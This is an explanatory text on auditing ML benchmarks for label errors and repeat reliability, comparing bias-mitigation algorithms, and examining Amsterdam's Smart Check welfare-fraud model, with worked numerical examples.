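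In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 26 of 300 questions were removed and one label was corrected. The table gives the average number of errors per model on four of the benchmarks, before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
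| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |
| MMLU (school mathematics part) | – | – | 5% |

In eight of the fourteen sets for which Vendrow and colleagues could make this comparison, more than half of the errors were due to faults in the benchmark. The assumption that the remaining failures were noise was therefore right for some benchmarks and badly wrong for others.

Cleaning the benchmarks also exposed real weaknesses that the noise had hidden. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems written to have prime-number answers, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Current models are much stronger, but the method still applies to them.

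The error counts are a lower bound, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model's answer matched the answer key. Human reviewers also make mistakes. On 100 questions that another team's experts had also checked, the two sets of labels differed once, because an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Finding bad labels from the pattern of answers

A hard question and a wrongly labelled one can both have low scores, but stronger models should do better on the hard question and worse on the mislabelled one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this difference. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version used here, the probability that a model's answer matches the label is:

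P = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, for instance by guessing. The ceiling, d, is the chance that a very strong model does.

For each question, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and flag the label if the second curve fits better. Suppose a question has two options, with c = 0.5, a = 1 and b = 0. With a ceiling of 1, a model two standard deviations below average matches the label 56% of the time, and a model two standard deviations above average matches it 94% of the time. With a ceiling of 0, the figures are 44% and 6%, so the stronger model matches the label less often, as expected if the label is wrong.

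They applied this to seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions, using the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious labels, 95% were wrong. A cruder method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagree with the label, reached 91.5%, so the statistics add only a little. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by weighing the judgements of several strong models. If the strongest models make the same mistake, the method could flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 could confirm the flag.

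Land and Bikel read the flagged questions themselves and found three common problems. Some labels followed a mechanical rule, such as preferring the reply that met a formatting instruction even though the other reply was better. Others were errors copied from older benchmarks. The rest belonged to questions with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options.

Several of the audited benchmarks test reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models on the scores. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which from the answers alone.

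### Flawed multiple-choice questions

A question can be a poor test even if its label is correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for three faults that teachers try to avoid: questions available online, options that give away the answer, and breaches of 19 rules for writing exam questions.

To check for giveaways, the researchers show models the options without the question. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which takes some of the knowledge being tested. So the researchers also ask models to guess the question, and count a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guessed question is wrong.

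Balepur and colleagues found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were online. Every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two writing rules. Models tended to score higher on questions that were online and lower on those with several writing errors. When the researchers discarded the questions with writing errors, the ranking of models changed by more than chance would explain. Unlike the 2021 study of images, this result is evidence that flaws in existing benchmarks affect how models rank.

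The strength of that evidence depends on the flags, which came from language models. GPT-5, the chosen judge, agreed with a human annotator on writing errors in research benchmarks 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. A judge that always answered "no error" would have agreed 74% of the time. Some of the rules concern style, such as putting numerical options in order, so breaking a rule does not necessarily mean the label is wrong.

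Fixing a benchmark can introduce new faults. MMLU-Pro made an existing benchmark harder by adding wrong options written by a language model. According to the audit, some of these options were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer.

### Cleaning with the models under test

Most of these methods use models to decide which labels people inspect, which can give those models an advantage if they are later ranked on the cleaned benchmark. Suppose models A and B each answer 960 of 1,000 questions correctly, but 50 of the labels are wrong. Each model's answers match ten of the wrong labels, though not the same ten, so both score 93%.

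Reviewers now inspect only the questions on which A disagrees with the key. They correct 40 labels and miss the ten wrong labels that A's answers match. A's score rises to 97%, because those ten wrong answers are marked correct. B's rises to only 95%, because its correct answers to the same questions are marked wrong. The corrected key has fewer errors, but it produces a two-point gap between equally good models. If reviewers had also inspected B's disagreements, they would have found all 50 errors, and both models would have scored 96%.

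Something like this may have affected the 2021 results. A ResNet-50 was used to flag ImageNet labels. When models were ranked on the mislabelled images, correcting the labels moved ResNet-50 from 20th place to second and put the smaller ResNet-18 first. Because of how these images were selected, ResNet-50's prediction had differed from the original label on all of them, and people had often accepted its prediction instead.

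Reviewers can also favour a model's suggestion. The online workers in that study saw the recorded label and the model's alternative side by side, and they chose the alternative for 25% of the flagged ImageNet photographs. Experts, who spent 13 times as long on each photograph, chose it for 18% and were more likely to say that neither label fitted.

Using a varied panel of models, as Vendrow and colleagues did, reduces the first problem but still misses errors in the key that all the models also make. Independent experts can help with the second. For the benchmark of word meanings, Philippov and colleagues used models only to select suspicious items, which three lexicographers then reviewed separately. Under a rule fixed in advance, two of the three had to agree. The process changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. To estimate what the models missed, someone also has to check a random sample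 of the labels the models did not flag, as the ImageNet experts did.

### Being right every time

Even with a perfect answer key, one attempt per question does not show whether a model would get it right again. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests had the same outcome in all three runs, although the models' overall scores barely changed between runs. An average is enough for ranking models, but someone who relies on a model for a particular task also needs to know how often it will fail when the task is repeated.

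Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all right is:

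C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four answers chosen from the six are all right is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying together the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

| Model | Single try | Four tries at one question | All 16 answers in a family |
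|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that average would be only 61%. It is higher because the failures cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try and all-16 scores are almost the same, so it usually fails the same questions every time. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

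When a model always fails a question, the question may be too hard for it, or the answer key may be wrong. This way of scoring magnifies errors in the key. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would get all 16 answers right in about 81% of families (0.95⁴). The researchers therefore audited the questions and discarded 115 of 251 families for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Claude Fable 5.2 later reviewed the failures and judged about 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct. That model was one of those tested, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% also suggests that few wrong labels remain.

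Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the scores do not show how often these models fail at everyday requests. A person working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. People were not tested on the variants or given repeated attempts, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

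## A large comparison of bias-mitigation algorithms

A developer who finds a gap between groups can choose from dozens of bias-mitigation algorithms. Researchers rank these on benchmarks, as they rank language models. The rankings can mislead for the same reasons, and also because researchers compare the methods on unequal terms. To correct for this, two researchers trained 11,000 models in 2023 and found that one of the simplest methods did at least as well as every other method they tested.

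A mitigation algorithm can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing gives some training examples more influence than others, so that group and label are unrelated in the weighted data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, calculate each person's weight like this:

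Weight = (size of the person's group × number of people with the person's label) ÷ (total number of people × number in that group with that label)

In one example, an employer accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants. Half of the ten applicants were women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if acceptance had nothing to do with sex, we would expect 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 accepted women. There are only two, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5.

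| | Number in the data | Number expected if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women accepted | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Men accepted | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, 60% of each sex count as accepted. A model trained on this data is less likely to favor men, and it does not need an applicant's sex as an input when it makes a decision. Deleting the column for sex is often not enough, because other columns can reveal it. But weighting can give a few people a lot of influence. Here, the one rejected man counts as much as the three rejected women together.

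Changing the data is the most popular approach among developers. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found it in 37.9% of the GitHub projects it examined, while post-processing was the least popular. Amsterdam tried reweighting, one way of changing the data, in a live welfare-fraud system.

### Training under a constraint

A developer can instead tell the training algorithm to find the most accurate model whose selection rates, or error rates, are nearly equal across groups. Most training software cannot handle such a condition directly. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn it into a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes cost more than others. For equal selection rates, it works like this:

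1. Train a model with the current costs.
2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Make it more expensive to select people from groups with a high rate, and cheaper to select people from groups with a low one.
4. Repeat until neither a new model nor new costs would change the result much. The final system picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

If pₐ is a group's share of the data and λₐ is the current penalty on that group, the extra cost of selecting one of its members is:

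λₐ ÷ pₐ − (sum of the penalties on all groups)

Suppose groups A and B each make up half the data, and A has the higher selection rate. With a penalty of 0.1 on A and none on B, selecting someone from A adds 0.1 ÷ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the loss, while selecting someone from B changes it by 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. An ordinary model selects anyone who is more than 50% likely to have the property. With the adjusted loss, the best thresholds are 55% for A and 45% for B.

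If each person's group is an input to the model, constrained training has much the same effect as giving each group its own threshold. Otherwise, the model has to rely on inputs that differ between groups, such as postcode.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. It generally matched or beat reweighing and post-processing. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Post-processing removed the gap but sometimes made more errors than constrained training.

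### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, change how a trained model's scores become decisions, without changing the model itself. Their goal, which they call equalised odds, is for every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

Suppose a bank scores 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. Each score threshold gives a true positive rate (the share of repayers accepted) and a false positive rate (the share of defaulters accepted). Plotting these pairs for one group gives that group's curve.

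| Threshold | Group A: repayers accepted | Group A: defaulters accepted | Group B: repayers accepted | Group B: defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Lenient | 90% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| None (accept everyone) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the bank cares only about accuracy, it should use the strict threshold for A, which gives 80% correct decisions, and the lenient one for B, which gives 70%. The score is more informative about A, so A's curve is higher. The two curves meet only where the bank accepts everyone or nobody, so no pair of useful thresholds gives both groups the same rates.

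The solution is a lottery in group A. The bank accepts everyone above the strict threshold, plus a random third of those below it. It then accepts 70% + 30% ÷ 3 = 80% of A's repayers and 10% + 90% ÷ 3 = 40% of A's defaulters, the same rates as in B. But accuracy in A falls from 80% to 70%, and nobody in B is better off.

Hardt and colleagues defend this by arguing that the bank now loses money because its score is poor for group B, which gives it a reason to collect better information about B. They also offer a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rates and needs no lottery.

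They estimated the costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that profits from any group of borrowers in which at least 82% do not default. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equalised odds was expensive because the scores were less accurate for minority borrowers, and decisions about all other borrowers had to be made equally inaccurate.

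### Why earlier comparisons were unequal

Many later papers reported methods that beat post-processing. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that two mistakes made such comparisons unreliable.

One concerns how much unfairness each method allows. Researchers usually applied post-processing so that the error rates were exactly equal, while the competing methods left a small gap. In the bank example, exact equality gives 70% accuracy overall. If the bank allows a gap of ten percentage points, it can use the lenient threshold for a random two-thirds of group A and the strict one for the rest. This raises accuracy in A to about 77% and overall accuracy to 73%. A new method that scored 73% with a ten-point gap would therefore look three points better than post-processing, but only because its error rates were less equal.

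The other mistake is to give a new method a stronger underlying model than the post-processing baseline. The new method may then outperform the baseline only because its predictions are better.

Cruz and Hardt address this problem with unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and choose the threshold for each group that maximizes accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the scores are. They can then post-process the scores at whatever tolerance for unfairness they want to compare.

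### The experiment with 11,000 models

The main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large census survey. Cruz and Hardt combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, giving 20 combinations including those with ordinary training. The fairness methods did not include reweighing. Two of them alter the data before training, and three, including two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' method, constrain the training.

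For each prediction task, the researchers trained every combination 50 times with different settings, which made 1,000 models per task. They did this for five census tasks with four racial groups, again for the same tasks with only Black and White people, and for a medical survey of 49,075 records. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate.

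The procedure for each task was:

1. Train the 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them on another 20%, and pick the one with the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness.
3. On the same 20%, find the best group thresholds for that one model at every level of permitted unfairness, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the last 20%.

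In all 11 evaluations, the most accurate model, once post-processed, matched or beat every other model at every level of unfairness, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Post-processing was also much faster. Choosing the thresholds usually took seconds once the scores were ready, while the main version of Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

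Fairness methods may still be useful during training. The models that Cruz and Hardt picked in step 2 all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but on three of the five census tasks the best one also used a fairness method.

| Task | Records | How the most accurate model was trained |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Ordinary training |
| Public health insurance | 1.1 million | Ordinary training |
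| Commuting time | 1.4 million | After removing correlations between the inputs and race |
| Employment | 2.3 million | After removing correlations between the inputs and race |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | With a constraint (a version of Agarwal and colleagues' method) |

These methods apparently produced slightly better scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped. They therefore advise finding the most accurate scores by any means, and then setting the thresholds.

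The experiment also showed that an easy test can make a method look better than it is. When Cruz and Hardt kept only Black and White people in the data, ordinary models already had gaps below ten points on four of the five census tasks. On two of those tasks the gap was below one point, so almost any method would look successful.

A 2016 theorem by Hardt and colleagues helps explain the result. If a score is close to the best possible prediction from the available information, the best thresholds on that score are close to the best possible fair rule. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing an imperfect model does badly. Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data, though the results from the small medical survey were too uncertain to rule one out.

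### Where the result may not apply

Cruz and Hardt tested only tables, with columns such as age and education, not images or text. Gradient boosting works very well on such data, so its scores may be near the best possible, as the theorem requires. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly reports that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many fairness methods across seven datasets, and that no method was best everywhere. However, the benchmark used different rules to choose the best ordinary model and the best fairness-trained ones, so this comparison may also be uneven. It did not settle whether group thresholds would perform best on images.

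The experiment covered only equal error rates. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes proofs that setting a separate threshold for each group is still the best rule for other goals, though the rule sometimes takes an unusual form. For example, when two groups must have the same precision, the best rule for one of them may be to accept people *below* a certain score.

Group thresholds also require the decision-maker to know each person's group. Many lenders and employers do not record race, and some people would refuse to disclose it. *CAFP* (2026) proposes a post-processing method that avoids the need to know a person's group by averaging two predictions for each person, made with different group values. This removes the group's direct effect on the score, but the group could still affect it indirectly through a postcode or job history.

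Even a lender that knows an applicant's race may not be allowed to use it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The thresholds in the bank example could give two applicants with the same score different answers because of their group, which would be hard to defend under such a law. European law has similar limits: Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male drivers had more accidents.

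For this reason, Kamiran and Calders treated group thresholds as a theoretical upper limit and developed methods that use the group only during training. Constrained training does not automatically solve the problem, because the model may still take the group as an input. Agarwal and colleagues gave their models this input in their tests to make the comparison with post-processing fair. If the law forbids using the group when making a decision, Cruz and Hardt's result does not show which of the remaining methods is best.

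### Comparisons since 2023

The belief that Cruz and Hardt challenged is still common. The 2026 review *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* says that constrained training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

Newer experiments suggest that group thresholds work less reliably in ordinary use than in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the version in Fairlearn, a popular software package, to eight evaluations that included lending, criminal justice, health care and education. The thresholds narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points.

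The five failures among the large gaps look like errors of measurement or procedure. Each became a success when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. Cruz and Hardt had used separate data from the start. A model's scores look more accurate on its own training examples, so thresholds that equalise the groups there may not do so for new people. The warning about small gaps is based on only four cases, but it is plausible because chance differences in the data can easily exceed two or three points.

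Narla also found that identical runs gave different results because Fairlearn made new random choices each time. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts its random generator, solved this for research. But a bank's decisions would still be partly random, so it might refuse an applicant on Monday and accept the same person with the same details on Tuesday.

*FairSelect* (2026) tested methods from several stages of the machine-learning pipeline and found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness. Many had no effect or widened the gaps between subgroups. Combining methods gave larger improvements on average. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), however, tested constrained training followed by post-processing on two tabular datasets and found that the combination usually performed between the two methods used alone.

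These findings conflict less than they seem to, because *FairSelect* averaged improvements in fairness, and some of the methods it tested greatly reduced predictive performance to achieve them. A combination can reduce a gap further and still be a worse trade-off than a single method with a looser tolerance. Unprocessing was designed to avoid this kind of unequal comparison.

### When fairness seems to cost accuracy

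All these trade-offs depend on the labels used to measure accuracy. Suppose an employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 50 of each sex are qualified. The employer's records wrongly list 20 of the qualified women as unqualified. One model reproduces the records exactly, and another selects all 100 qualified applicants.

| | Women selected | Accuracy on the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
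| Model that copies the records | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Model that selects everyone qualified | 50 | 90% | 100% |

Equal selection rates came with a ten-point gain in accuracy, but an evaluator who has only the records would report a ten-point loss.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested how often this happens with imperfect models. They needed data with both correct and biased labels, so they treated the rearrest labels in the COMPAS data as correct and added bias to a copy. They also removed some people so that the groups had equal base rates. They then trained several models on the biased copy, some with fairness methods. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model when scored against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when scored against the original labels, and this advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

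Wick and colleagues also ran the experiment without assuming equal base rates. When the groups' base rates really differed, making selection rates more equal reduced true accuracy until the label bias was large enough, after which it increased accuracy. So greater fairness can appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't, but a developer needs some evidence about the labels before assuming that this has happened.

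*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in a school-performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. It also found that methods with a better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This seriously qualifies any ranking of methods, including Cruz and Hardt's, which used only recorded labels. Their census labels, such as income and employment, are probably less biased than hiring decisions or arrests. Their medical survey label is more doubtful. It recorded whether a person used medical services at least ten times in a year, which would be a poor proxy for need for the same reasons that spending is.

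The type of error in the data also affects which method works. In the hiring example with ten applicants, suppose a third woman was accepted but her record is missing. Giving the other two accepted women a weight of 1.5 makes up for her. If the employer unfairly rejected a qualified woman, her record is still labelled "rejected", and reweighing does not correct that label. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined Wick and colleagues' experiment, found that reweighing corrected for missing people but not for biased labels. Wick and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite. In their tests, reweighing helped with biased labels, but when accepted people were missing from one group's training data, it overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group.

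### Debiased words that kept their gender

A mitigation method can also succeed on the chosen measure but leave most of the bias in place. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings learn stereotypes from the text used to train them. In one well-known example, an embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

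The usual way to measure this bias is to subtract the numbers for "she" from those for "he", which gives a gender direction, and then measure how far a word lies along it. Two groups had developed methods that greatly reduced bias by this measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that put most of the gender information in the last number of each list, so that users could drop that number.

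To see what can go wrong, suppose each word is represented by two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is (−0.4, 0.7), "receptionist" is (−0.3, 0.8) and "captain" is (0.4, −0.6). Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by the usual measure. But "nurse" and "receptionist" are still close together on the second number, at 0.7 and 0.8, and "captain" is still far from both, at −0.6.

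Gonen and Goldberg found that real embeddings behave like this. They took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most towards a gender, 500 for each, and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity, without giving it any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

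| | Bolukbasi and colleagues: before | After | Zhao and colleagues: standard version | Debiased version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses the original leaning | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer words associated with men, although none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she". Gonen and Goldberg did not build such a program, so their tests show that the information is available but do not measure how much a real system would use it. Researchers who edit a language model's internal representations to remove a bias can run the same kind of check by training a new classifier on the edited representations and testing whether it can still predict the group.

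## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam used one of these methods, reweighting the training data, on a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate. In a first test the model, called Smart Check, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Reweighting removed most of that gap on stored applications. But in a live pilot in 2023 the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the model.

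*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of public-sector systems in use exist. Smart Check is an exception because the city gave journalists the system's code and documents. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains.

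### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass a suspicious one to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found something. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city also wanted to keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay.

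Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes it as an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, though they knew other inputs could be correlated with these.

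The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Its label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret the term differently. Only investigated applicants had a label. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worthy", whereas in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

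### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before reweighting:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on three of the measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged among all applicants, but 70% more likely among those whose applications did not need investigating.

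Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these figures. It is probably the city's first test on stored applications, known as the pre-pilot, for which Lighthouse Reports gives a difference of 30% in wrongful selection. However, dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not need investigating, which is 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. The other 60% and 47% counted as worth investigating, which is closer to the training data than to ordinary practice. Caseworkers could not wrongly flag 18 people in 100 if they flag only 7 in total, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many people would face a needless investigation in normal use.

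The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate was too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. The false positive share is also more practical because the city can calculate it from the total number of applicants and the outcomes for those it flagged. For the false positive rate, it would also have to find out how many unflagged applications were in order.

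The drawback is that the false positive share doesn't account for how many people in each group could be wrongly flagged. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 14 of every 100 applicants in each group. With the base rates above, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would have a 35% chance of being flagged (14 out of 40), compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant (14 out of 53).

### A test without consequences

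For the pre-pilot, the city ran the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' past decisions, which few developers do, and found the opposite bias.

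The city then gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants labelled worth investigating and to Western applicants labelled not worth investigating, and more weight to everyone else. On stored applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The table shows which group was more often wrongly flagged at each stage.

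| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, stored applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, stored applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made that gap larger. A spokesperson later told the reporters that the city's bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

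### The live pilot

The pilot used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August 2023, while the city's pages give April as the start. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the number increased, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers used to pick. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was stopping the project.

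The pilot had no separate human process to compare the model with. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody knows which of the 1,600 applications they would have flagged. The Pulitzer Center story says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, suggests how both accounts could be partly right. An employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and staff could still refer applications that the model had passed. These employees were checking the model's choices rather than selecting applications independently.

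With stored data, a developer can change the threshold or retrain the model, run it again on the same cases, and compare the results with caseworkers' decisions. But such a test cannot show who will apply next year or how staff will react to a flag. A live pilot can show both, but each applicant goes through only one process, and a comparison with earlier years mixes the effect of the model with changes in who applied. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the two kinds of reading. Amsterdam could have done the same by leaving a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

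### Why the results reversed

Lighthouse Reports considers the worse performance difficult to explain, but suspects that the threshold was too low. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were well calibrated there. A score of 0.56 then meant a 56% chance, or odds of 0.56 to 0.44. If only 7% of new applicants are worth investigating, Bayes' rule gives:

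New odds = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096

This is a probability of about 9%. To bring the probability at the threshold back to 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. The true share may well be above 7%, because that figure only counts the people whom caseworkers flagged, and most flagged applicants score above the threshold. Still, a threshold set for the training data would lead to too many investigations, as happened here. The threshold alone does not explain why the bias changed direction.

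Reweighting could explain part of that change. The weights offset the link between nationality and the label in the training data. If that link was weaker among new applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and put Dutch applicants at a disadvantage. But this cannot explain the reversal between men and women. The reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often on stored applications, then women more often in the pilot. The weights were the same both times, so the difference must come from the applicants, how staff judged them, or chance.

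With 1,600 applications, the difference could well be due to chance. Suppose half were from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, about 22% more women than men. In groups of this size, a gap of up to about 25 people in either direction could easily arise by chance. If the model wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the difference would still be about 22%, but the gap would be slightly larger than chance normally produces. The 22% is therefore hard to interpret without the counts. The reporters also compared several overlapping groups, which makes it more likely that at least one gap is accidental.

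The labels may have changed too. A flag counts as wrong when an employee decides the application did not need investigating, and the city had admitted that these decisions were open to interpretation. If staff in the pilot overlooked small mistakes more often in women's applications, the model would appear to wrongly flag women more often, even if it treated identical applications the same. The city could have tested this by having two employees separately judge a sample of applications without telling them which ones the model had flagged.

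### Does reducing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports argues from the reweighting that when groups have different base rates, reducing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. Something like this happened in Amsterdam, where the gap in false positive rates narrowed and the gap in false discovery rates grew. This is unsurprising, because a model that flags fewer non-Dutch applicants drops its least certain flags on them. The remaining flags are more often right, and they were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants.

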